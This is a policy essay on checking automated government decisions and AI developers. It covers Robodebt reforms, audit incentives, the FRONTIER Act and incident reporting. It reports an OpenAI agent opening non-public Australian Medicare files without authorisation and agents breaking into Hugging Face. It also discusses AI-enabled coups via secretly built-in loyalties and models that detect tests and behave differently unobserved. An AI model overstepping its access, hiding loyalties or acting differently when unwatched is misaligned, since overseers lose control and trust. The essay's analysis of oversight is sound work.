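Australia has repaired some of the checks that failed during Robodebt. In July 2023, the Royal Commission recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions. People would have a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of how the software works, and independent experts could examine its rules. The commission also suggested giving a public body the power to audit such systems. That November, the government accepted nearly all of the recommendations, at least in principle. The framework, a central reform, was still at the consultation stage a year and a half after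 the report, with the consultation running from November 2024 to January 2025.

The appeals system changed sooner, with a new Administrative Review Tribunal opening in October 2024. The tribunal must publish decisions with significant implications for government policy or administration, and its president's functions include telling ministers about systemic problems that emerge from its cases. This is an improvement on Robodebt, when the department could lose the same argument repeatedly without the public noticing.

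From 10 December 2026, privacy law also requires federal agencies and many companies to disclose which kinds of significant decisions they make with substantial help from software. The duty covers simple formulas as well as AI. But a claimant will learn only that a computer was involved, not that it divided her annual income by 26. An auditor with access to the records could test such a formula on thousands of people before the agency sent its first letter, while a tribunal hears only from those who appeal.

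### How a court would review an AI-drafted rule

Suppose that the US Department of Transportation goes ahead with its plan and issues a pipeline safety rule that Gemini drafted. Once the rule is final, a company or group that it harms can sue. The judges examine the rule, the agency's reasons, and the evidence and comments it collected, and they have to set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, lists the Supreme Court's grounds for that finding:

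- The agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
- Its explanation is too implausible to reflect expertise or a mere difference of opinion.

A rule with sound reasons could pass this test even if a model wrote most of the text. But if the preamble cites a study that doesn't exist to justify a valve standard, no evidence supports the explanation.

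A court can also strike down a rule because the agency ignored a significant public comment. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Suppose an engineer writes that a proposed valve will jam at −30°C. If the software files her letter under "opposes" and nobody reads further, the preamble to the final rule won't mention cold weather. A challenger can then prove the failure with the letter and the preamble, which are both public, without knowing that the agency used AI.

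It would be much harder to argue that officials had rubber-stamped the model's work. Ascher considers this argument reasonable but untested. Courts normally presume that officials did their jobs properly and rarely let challengers question them about how they reached a decision, so the challenger would need evidence such as a leaked email.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI-drafted regulation yet. Judge Lin's August ruling found the Pentagon's action against Anthropic arbitrary and capricious, as Techdirt notes, but that case concerned the treatment of a supplier. Future challenges may also achieve less, because the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they may not, a faulty safety rule could stay in force for everyone who didn't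 sue.

### Making agencies disclose their use of AI

Challengers would have an easier time if agencies had to disclose how they used AI. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that they may already have to. Courts have long required agencies to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. His organisation, Governing for Impact, therefore sent the federal personnel office 11 questions about a proposed rule on the status of civil servants. The questions included which AI product the office had used, what prompts staff had entered, what output they had received and how they had checked it.

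The personnel office probably has to give a reasoned reply to the legal arguments, but that duty doesn't require it to hand over the prompts. It is also unclear whether the duty would cover a model that only polished the wording. Anyone can instead petition an agency to adopt a general disclosure rule, and a court can review a refusal. Such a rule would save campaigners from asking the same questions about every new regulation. But the Transportation Department's policy of deleting prompts after seven days could leave little to disclose.

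The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, is now seeking input for a study of how they process comments, including with "algorithmic tools". National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026) gives 28 December as the deadline for submissions. The conference's recommendations aren't binding, though agencies often follow them.

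### The "Fourth Settlement"

Caputo thinks AI could make agencies easier to check. In his account, governments create expert agencies because some problems are too complicated for judges and legislators. The same expertise makes the agencies' decisions hard to follow, so courts check the procedure instead of the substance, and agencies protect themselves with more paperwork. The EPA recently took three years to change one number in its limit for fine particles, and wrote a 200-page preamble to justify it.

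Caputo argues that American law has settled this conflict three times, after the railways, the Depression and the rise of complex science. A fourth settlement would use AI to make complicated decisions easier to understand. A congressional aide could ask which assumption drives a cost estimate and what happens if it changes. Someone who loses a disability claim could learn what evidence was missing, instead of just getting a form letter.

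Three legal changes would go with this. Agencies would have to keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on, covering its purpose, data, tests, known failures, vendor limits and changes. Because the dossier would be part of the record that courts review, people could sue over its gaps, which they can't do under M-25-21. Agencies would also have to give notice of any update that materially changes decisions. Finally, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put its system through a proper independent audit.

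The rule on updates fills a gap, because a new version of a model can change decisions without any change in the law. Suppose an office refuses 30% of 200,000 claims a year. If a new version of its model refuses 33%, another 6,000 people a year lose their claims. Even if the rate stays at 30%, 6,000 people who would have passed could now fail while 6,000 others now pass, so 12,000 people would get a different answer. An agency should therefore run both versions on the same old files and count the decisions that differ.

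The main problem is that the agency would control many of the tools that explain its decisions. Caputo acknowledges that the agency could make these tools stress a proposal's advantages and play down its drawbacks. He suggests that an independent body check samples of the explanations, and that agencies present the best case for the alternatives. That might work for regulations, where well-funded opponents will look for slanted answers. It is less convincing for benefits claims, because a claimant who gets a clear, polite but wrong explanation may decide not to appeal, and nobody else will be checking what she was told.

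Congress could avoid part of the problem by having GAO run its own tools, as Caputo also proposes. But those tools could read only what the agency had put in the record. The Robodebt Cabinet proposal left out averaging, so even a perfect summary of it would have too. So GAO would also need the power to demand internal legal advice and raw case data.

Relying on audits carries a similar risk. Caputo would combine auditors inside the agency, outside auditors such as GAO and the inspectors general, and a central review of the most important systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. The president controls the agency's auditors and the central review, and has shown that he can remove inspectors general. The government could then use a mistaken audit to defend a flawed system in court, as Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's report to defend theirs. Caputo would still let challengers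 win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but a person fighting over a few hundred dollars can't pay a statistician to find one. Judges could reduce the danger by deferring to an audit only if it measured how often the system was wrong and neither the agency nor the president could dismiss the auditor.

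## Who can check the companies that build the systems?

An agency can examine every decision its software makes and still know little about the model underneath, because it usually rents the model. The developer keeps the training data, the results of its internal tests, and the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Agency staff can submit old files and check the answers, but this is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose they try 3,000 files and never see the model confuse two people with the same name. If the model makes that mistake once in every 1,000 files, the chance that they would miss it is

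(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

So they can't confidently rule out an error rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 errors in an office that decides a million cases a year. Even if they find a flaw, only the developer can retrain the model. Hundreds of other offices may rent the same model, and it would be wasteful for each to search for the same flaw separately.

A model can also cause trouble for a government that isn't using it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health website, and the company told the government 84 days later.

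### Five ways to check a developer

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Expertise | Sanctions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-policing (White House Accord) | Low | Complete | High | None in law | Hours, if managers want to act |
| Private auditors (Illinois, California, embedded evaluators) | Depends on who picks and pays them | Whatever the law or contract provides | High, but few people have it | Usually none of their own | Weeks or months |
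| State testing institutes (Britain, US) | Independent of companies, but not of ministers | By agreement | High | None | Days or weeks, often before release |
| Regulator with fines (EU AI Office) | Independent of companies, but part of the European Commission | Can demand documents and access to the model | Has to compete with companies for staff | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal | Months or years |
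| Courts (draft CLAIM Act) | High | Can order disclosure once someone sues | Rely on expert witnesses | Damages | Years, and after the harm |

A country needs more than one of these arrangements because the people with the best access are the least independent, and the bodies that can impose the strongest sanctions are the slowest to act. The people and bodies involved also have to share information. A testing institute that finds a dangerous flaw can do little about it unless it can tell a regulator, and a court can't help a victim who never learns which model harmed her.

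### Self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

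The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and agree on easy tests without breaking its promise. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the victims when a model causes harm. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

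Self-policing is still useful, because a company's own engineers will often be the first to see a problem and can stop a training run the same day. The board committee could help them if managers ignore their warnings. But the Accord is least effective when the board itself would rather launch the product, which is also when it matters most.

The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies would probably face less legal risk if a law required the controls. Congress has had three years to write such a law since President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023.

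### State testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose researchers test frontier models, often before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Both can work with security agencies, which have knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors usually can't see. Developers don't pay for the tests, so neither body risks losing a fee by reporting bad news.

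Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. A company that dislikes this year's findings can offer less access next year. The institutes' staff know this, and it may affect what they publish.

CAISI also has a weak legal footing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so the administration could reorganise or close it fairly easily. The administration already changed the institute's focus in 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, but its guidelines would stay voluntary. Trump's executive order that same week asked developers for early access to their models, also on a voluntary basis.

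### The EU AI Office

The EU has gone further. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and ask the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access, so the Office, unlike the testing institutes, doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

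These powers have gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover an experimental model used only internally, such as the one in the Australian incident.

Withdrawal is also an awkward sanction because it punishes the model's users as well as its developer. If ministries and hospitals depend on a model, the Commission will hesitate to remove it, and the developer will know that. Fines and orders to fix a particular fault are more credible threats. Governments could make withdrawal more credible by staying able to switch suppliers.

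### Liability

A court can order a company to pay for harm even if no regulator foresaw it. According to National Law Review, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer in the US when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. The act would leave state laws in force.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult without knowing how it trained and tested the model. The CLAIM Act would seemingly shift attention to what the system did. If an agent copies a company's customer records without permission, the victim could cite the law that forbids a person to do so. But many such laws depend on intent, so judges would have to decide what it means for software to intend something, or Congress would have to tell them to ignore the question.

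Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has listed, and lawyers can use a lawsuit to obtain internal documents. It works badly for small harms spread over many people, because nobody sues over $40 unless lawyers can combine the claims. It is also of little use against a disaster that would cost more than the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance would help a little, partly because insurers would have a reason to inspect the developer before anything went wrong.

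### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It combines several of these arrangements. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out its main provisions:

- It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Officials could change the threshold by rule.
- Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how they assess those risks, secure the model's weights, respond to incidents and decide whether to release a model.
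- They would also have to report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports.
- The very largest would have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.
- An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, license the verifiers and evaluate the incident reports.

The June draft was more specific about timing and required audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples between audits. The draft set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026) expects this to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial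 Intelligence Act of 2026*. A revenue threshold spares small firms the expense of audits, but a new laboratory with wealthy investors and no products could train a dangerous model and stay below it.

Trahan is now revising the bill. Besides leaving stricter state laws in place, the new version would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer lets AI do most of the work of building its next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Auditors would then examine work inside the laboratory, where a problem could arise long before a release. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, instead wants independent audits before release and safety standards written by a federal standards agency. The two ideas are compatible, and a developer with several releases a year might need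 both.

The bill's auditing provisions may have the best prospects. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and third-party audits. The developers may like audits partly because they expect to choose the auditor.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Illinois requires safety audits under its frontier safety law, SB 315, and California this autumn created a process for validating AI auditors, the subject of SB 813 and AB 1405. Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less to stop competent ones from favoring a client they want to hire them again.

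Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem and can either report it or describe it as minor. A harsh report has a chance c of costing it the client, whose future fees are worth V. If it plays the problem down, there is a chance q that somebody finds out, in which case it loses L in fines and lost business. Honesty pays only if

q × L > c × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $20 million to an auditor, a harsh report loses the client half the time, and one in ten hidden problems comes to light. To deter the auditor from hiding problems, L, its loss when one is discovered, must exceed $100 million. A small audit firm would go bankrupt before losing that much. Raising q, the chance of discovery, is more practical. If a public inspector rechecked enough audits to uncover half of the hidden problems, a loss of just over $20 million would be enough.

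The conflict is worse in the AI audit market because it has so few customers. If the law covers five developers, an auditor that loses one of them loses a fifth of its possible customers.

Finance has long experience with this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen in 2002. The risk of losing the whole firm didn't keep the partners on the Enron account honest, probably because they gained from keeping the client while the rest of the firm shared the risk.

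Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect and punish auditors. The White House Accord has an equivalent of the directors' committee but nothing like the consulting ban or the public board. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system would be closer to the public board, provided the Commerce Department has enough staff to recheck audits.

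Rules of this kind don't prevent every failure. Europe also had rules on auditors' independence when the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020. EY had approved its accounts for years, and €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Financial auditors at least have agreed accounting standards, whereas AI auditors have no accepted test for whether a safeguard is good enough, so they can be lenient without breaking any rule.

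A regulator could instead assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the benefit may not have come mainly from the payment. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a model. But the combination worked well enough that a legislature writing an AI audit law should need a good reason to let developers choose their own auditors.

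### The case for private auditors

The main argument for licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the model. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Fathom (2026) therefore supports a law that sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

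Licensing private verifiers is a good answer to the pacing problem, because they can replace an outdated test within a week, without waiting for a new law. They can also pay more than most governments, which matters when the few hundred people who can do this work could also work for a developer. And they can be less exposed to politics than a state institute, though this advantage shrinks if a presidential appointee can revoke their licences.

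The scandals in finance also give a somewhat unfair picture of auditors, because newspapers don't report the thousands of ordinary mistakes that auditors correct before companies publish their accounts. Even a timid auditor might have made OpenAI search its agents' logs sooner.

Competition could go wrong, though, because verifiers will compete to satisfy whoever chooses them. Verifiers chosen by the government have a reason to find problems, while those chosen by developers have a reason to be quick and agreeable. Fathom also concedes that the bill should let the government push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that power, a developer could leave a serious weakness open until it caused harm, even after a verifier had reported it.

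Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the laboratory for weeks or months. They can see unreleased models and talk to the engineers, so they may notice things that an auditor with a checklist wouldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators, but could presumably withdraw that promise. METR has worked inside Anthropic this way, but Anthropic's redactions kept other outsiders from properly checking the findings. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to send an unredacted report to a regulator, while the public version leaves out real security secrets.

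### A test of incident reporting

The Australian incident involved an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally. Its task was to find out how much the government spent on certain medicines. It had trouble finding the figures and, without OpenAI's authorisation, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and others, gives the fullest timeline.

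| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

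The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent didn't reach individual patients' records, and the Australian government has seen no evidence that it did, but neither has released the logs. It is also unclear whether the access was unlawful. The news site The Record looked at old versions of the portal and found that it may have let guests in by design.

House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. These incidents include cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Under that request, if OpenAI detected this incident on 15 August, it would have had to report it by 17 August, 60 days after it happened. The June draft of the federal law allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. If those 15 days also ran from detection, the deadline would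 have been 30 August.

The 48-hour rule would thus have cut the 84-day delay by 24 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that period. OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old activity after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without that much bigger incident, the Australians might have waited even longer. A deadline that runs from detection can even give a company a reason not to look. Legislators should therefore combine the deadline with a duty to monitor what agents do, and have auditors check how quickly the monitoring finds planted incidents.

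OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-stage duty would solve this by requiring the company to send a short notice within 48 hours and a full report some weeks later. The first notice will sometimes be wrong, but an agency can close a portal for a day while it waits for the details.

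It also matters who receives the reports. House Democrats asked for reports to Congress, which might not have informed Services Australia. Even when OpenAI wrote to the right agency, it used a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the warning took another five days to reach the cyber security agency. Governments need one address for such reports, with someone on duty. Lau and colleagues report that a new group of US House members plans to use its contacts in industry and government to respond rapidly to AI incidents. The group may help inform Congress, but an investigator with a legal right to the logs would learn more.

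A reporting law also has to define an incident. OpenAI notified a second Australian agency on 10 September, a third on 18 September and a fourth on 24 September. It said the activity at the fourth didn't meet its disclosure thresholds, because the data seemed to be public, but it hasn't explained what those thresholds are. CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* says the company's models also visited American government websites, mostly for "routine research tasks", according to the company, which expects to notify more organisations. Requiring a report of every visit would overwhelm regulators. But if the developer alone decides which visits count, nobody else can tell whether it has left out the embarrassing ones. A regulator could set the threshold and check a random sample of the cases the company decided not to report.

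### Beyond national borders

Australia's government could set up a taskforce and refer the matter to a parliamentary committee, but the model and most of the evidence were in another country. The FRONTIER Act might not have helped, since its published summaries mention reports to federal officials and state attorneys general, but not to foreign governments. A large market such as the EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Smaller countries have less influence, and even the EU can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

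The US and China are home to most of the leading developers, so an agreement between the two countries would cover much of the problem. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

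The channel depends on national reporting laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on when to warn each other. Experts disagree about what would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident in China like the Medicare one would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

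By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Reducing that risk is the best reason to have the channel, and the two countries don't need to trust each other much to do it, as long as each believes the other would rather avoid an accidental war.

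Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The most concrete result reported so far comes from the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

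Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and leave the choice of individual targets to software. Even the narrower version would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would check that the other is complying, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

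## What changes if AI systems become more capable than the officials who use them?

A promise that humans will take part in military decisions means little if those humans can't tell when the software is wrong. The same problem arises when a minister signs a regulation or a judge signs an order. AI has already outperformed federal judges at applying a clear rule to agreed facts, and it may overtake officials in more of their work. Several scholars have asked how that would affect government. Their arguments are about systems that mostly don't exist yet, so today's evidence can't settle them, but it can show which premises are weak.

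### Could people still know the law?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules have to meet eight requirements to count as law. The rules must be general, public, clear, free of contradictions and reasonably stable. They must apply to the future and ask only for what people can do, and officials must follow them too.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that very capable AI could violate several of these requirements. A model that drafts in seconds could change rules faster than people can learn them, or justify a ruling with reasoning that no person can follow. It could impose rules requiring precautions against so many remote risks that only another AI could comply. Rules that adapted in real time, such as a private speed limit for each driver that changed by the minute, would be neither general nor public.

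The argument assumes that AI will be able to write such rules, that governments will adopt them, and that people won't get a reliable explanation. The second assumption is the easiest to resist, at least where speed is concerned. If a rule changes every k days and a business needs L days to adapt to each version, then

share of time up to date = 1 − L/k

as long as L is less than k. A bakery that needs 30 days to adapt to a new labelling rule is up to date 92% of the time if the rule changes once a year, and 25% of the time if it changes every 40 days. If it changes every 30 days, the bakery never catches up. But a government can choose k however fast it drafts. Britain, for example, has had a policy of bringing many business regulations into force on just two dates a year.

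Obscurity is harder to fix. The law is already too long for people to read. The American Code of Federal Regulations has more than 180,000 pages, which would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years, to read at two minutes a page. People rely on lawyers, and a cheap AI that explained the rules well would leave most of them better informed than they are today. But a lawyer can read a ruling and tell her client that it is wrong. If no person can follow the reasoning, the client has to trust a second AI, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Kolt expects a handful of underlying models to power most legal software, so the same model might draft a rule, interpret it in court and explain it to the losing party.

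So far, laws written by AI have been ordinary and easy to understand. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the other councillors didn't realize this until the sponsor told them. The AI-drafted bills that worry lawyers in Congress contain wrong definitions, which a person can find and correct.

Researchers could watch for a change by giving lawyers a rule and 100 invented cases and asking them to predict how the agency or court would decide each one. If lawyers predict as accurately with AI-drafted rules as with others, Kolt's concern is premature. If their accuracy falls with AI-drafted rules while a model's stays high, people are losing the ability to know the law without AI.

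Kolt also worries about enforcement. Police and inspectors miss most minor offences, but AI could detect nearly all of them. Enforcing the law that consistently would meet Fuller's last requirement better than any existing government does, but it could still be oppressive. For instance, patchy enforcement of laws against gay sex gave many people room to live together and campaign for repeal. Under perfect enforcement, the state could punish campaigners before a court heard their case. Legislators would at least have to reconsider the penalties. If one offender in ten now gets a $200 fine, the average cost of an offence is $20. If software caught everyone and the fine stayed at $200, the law would become ten times as harsh without legislators voting for the change.

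### Would states still need their citizens?

People could also lose influence over laws that they understand perfectly well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a coup or a rebellious AI. Applied to the state, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes, and people to staff the army, the police and the civil service.
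2. AI could do much of that work and generate much of the taxable income.
3. States that automate will gain an advantage over those that don't, so holding back will be costly.
4. A state that needs its citizens less also loses less by ignoring them.
5. The economy and culture won't correct this, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion.

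Citizens might not notice for a long time that officials were losing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people get richer, crime falls and elections continue, but politicians ask AI what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. A booming economy therefore wouldn't prove that people still controlled their government. In the worst case, people couldn't afford basic necessities because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy.

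The point about taxes is easy to illustrate. Let s be labour's share of national income, and let a and b be the tax rates on income from labour and from capital. Then

workers' share of tax revenue = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s))

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. If labour were taxed at a hypothetical 30% and capital at 20%, workers would provide 69% of the revenue from these taxes. If AI then reduced labour's share to 20% and tax rates stayed the same, workers would provide 27%. The economy would have to grow by only 18% to make up the lost revenue, so the government could become much less dependent on workers without collecting less tax.

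It is less clear that such a government would stop responding to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries authoritarian or many oil states would have been authoritarian anyway. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that growing reliance on oil made them less democratic. Norway is probably the better comparison for today's democracies, since they too already have democratic institutions.

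Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account leaves out conflict. He says it includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society in this account slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has done, and their response can change what happens next. This year's votes against data centres support him, because voters acted long before AI had replaced most workers. But he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

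Kulveit and colleagues expect opposition to weaken as states use AI for surveillance and policing. So protest would work best early, while strikes are still disruptive and the police might side with the protesters. The slow adoption of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor predict would leave more time for protest.

Pensioners are a stronger objection to the argument than Norway. Most no longer work, and many take more from the state than they pay in, but politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Votes can evidently protect people the state doesn't need. But votes matter only if someone makes a losing government leave office, and so far that has been the job of human officials, police and soldiers. The argument therefore depends less on who pays taxes than on who would enforce an election result.

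There is little evidence today. Labour's share of income would have to fall a long way before anyone could test the claim about taxes. If it did fall, and governments continued for a decade to protect the rights and incomes of people without jobs, the argument would look much weaker. It would look stronger if the governments that relied least on workers were also the first to ignore large majorities in polls or restrict protests.

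Governments could lose some of their ability to check AI's work even before AI systems become more capable than officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. A ministry that expects software to draft its regulations may stop training junior drafters. Ten years later, it would have nobody senior enough to check the drafts, even if the software never became good enough to work alone. Governments could detect this now by counting how many of their staff can still do a task without AI.

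### Who would refuse an illegal order?

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote for an end to martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because fewer people are needed if AI can do their work. The AI systems could be openly loyal to the person seeking power, or a developer could secretly build a loyalty into them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself.

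Suppose that an illegal plan needs 200 people, that each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all of them comply is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.02

If an order needs 200 soldiers and each independently has a 98% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If software replaces 190 of them, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they watch what others do and a ruler picks loyal ones. One refusal often isn't enough to stop an order, either. But the example shows why the number of people involved matters even when each is very likely to obey.

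The argument is weakest on physical force, because software can't occupy a parliament building without large numbers of capable robots. It is more convincing about office work. A president who wants to cut off an opposition city's funding, or find everyone who attended a protest, needs clerks and analysts, and AI can already do part of their work.

Human officials also can't always be relied on to refuse illegal orders. Many Robodebt officials had reason to doubt that the debts were lawful, but most of them carried on. A model that reliably refused illegal orders might protect people better than officials who are worried about losing their jobs.

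### AI that follows the law

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The idea comes from the law on human agents. An employee whose boss tells her to shred evidence still has to obey the law, partly so that the boss can't benefit by getting her to commit the crime.

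Kolt describes two ways to make software comply. One is to threaten it with penalties, such as switching it off. This suits what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who cares only about consequences. But penalties might not deter an AI, and people might be unable to switch off one much more capable than they are. The other way is to train the software to treat the law as a standard for its own conduct, much as the philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people do in a healthy legal system. But a model can often tell when researchers are testing it, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that it would behave the same way unobserved.

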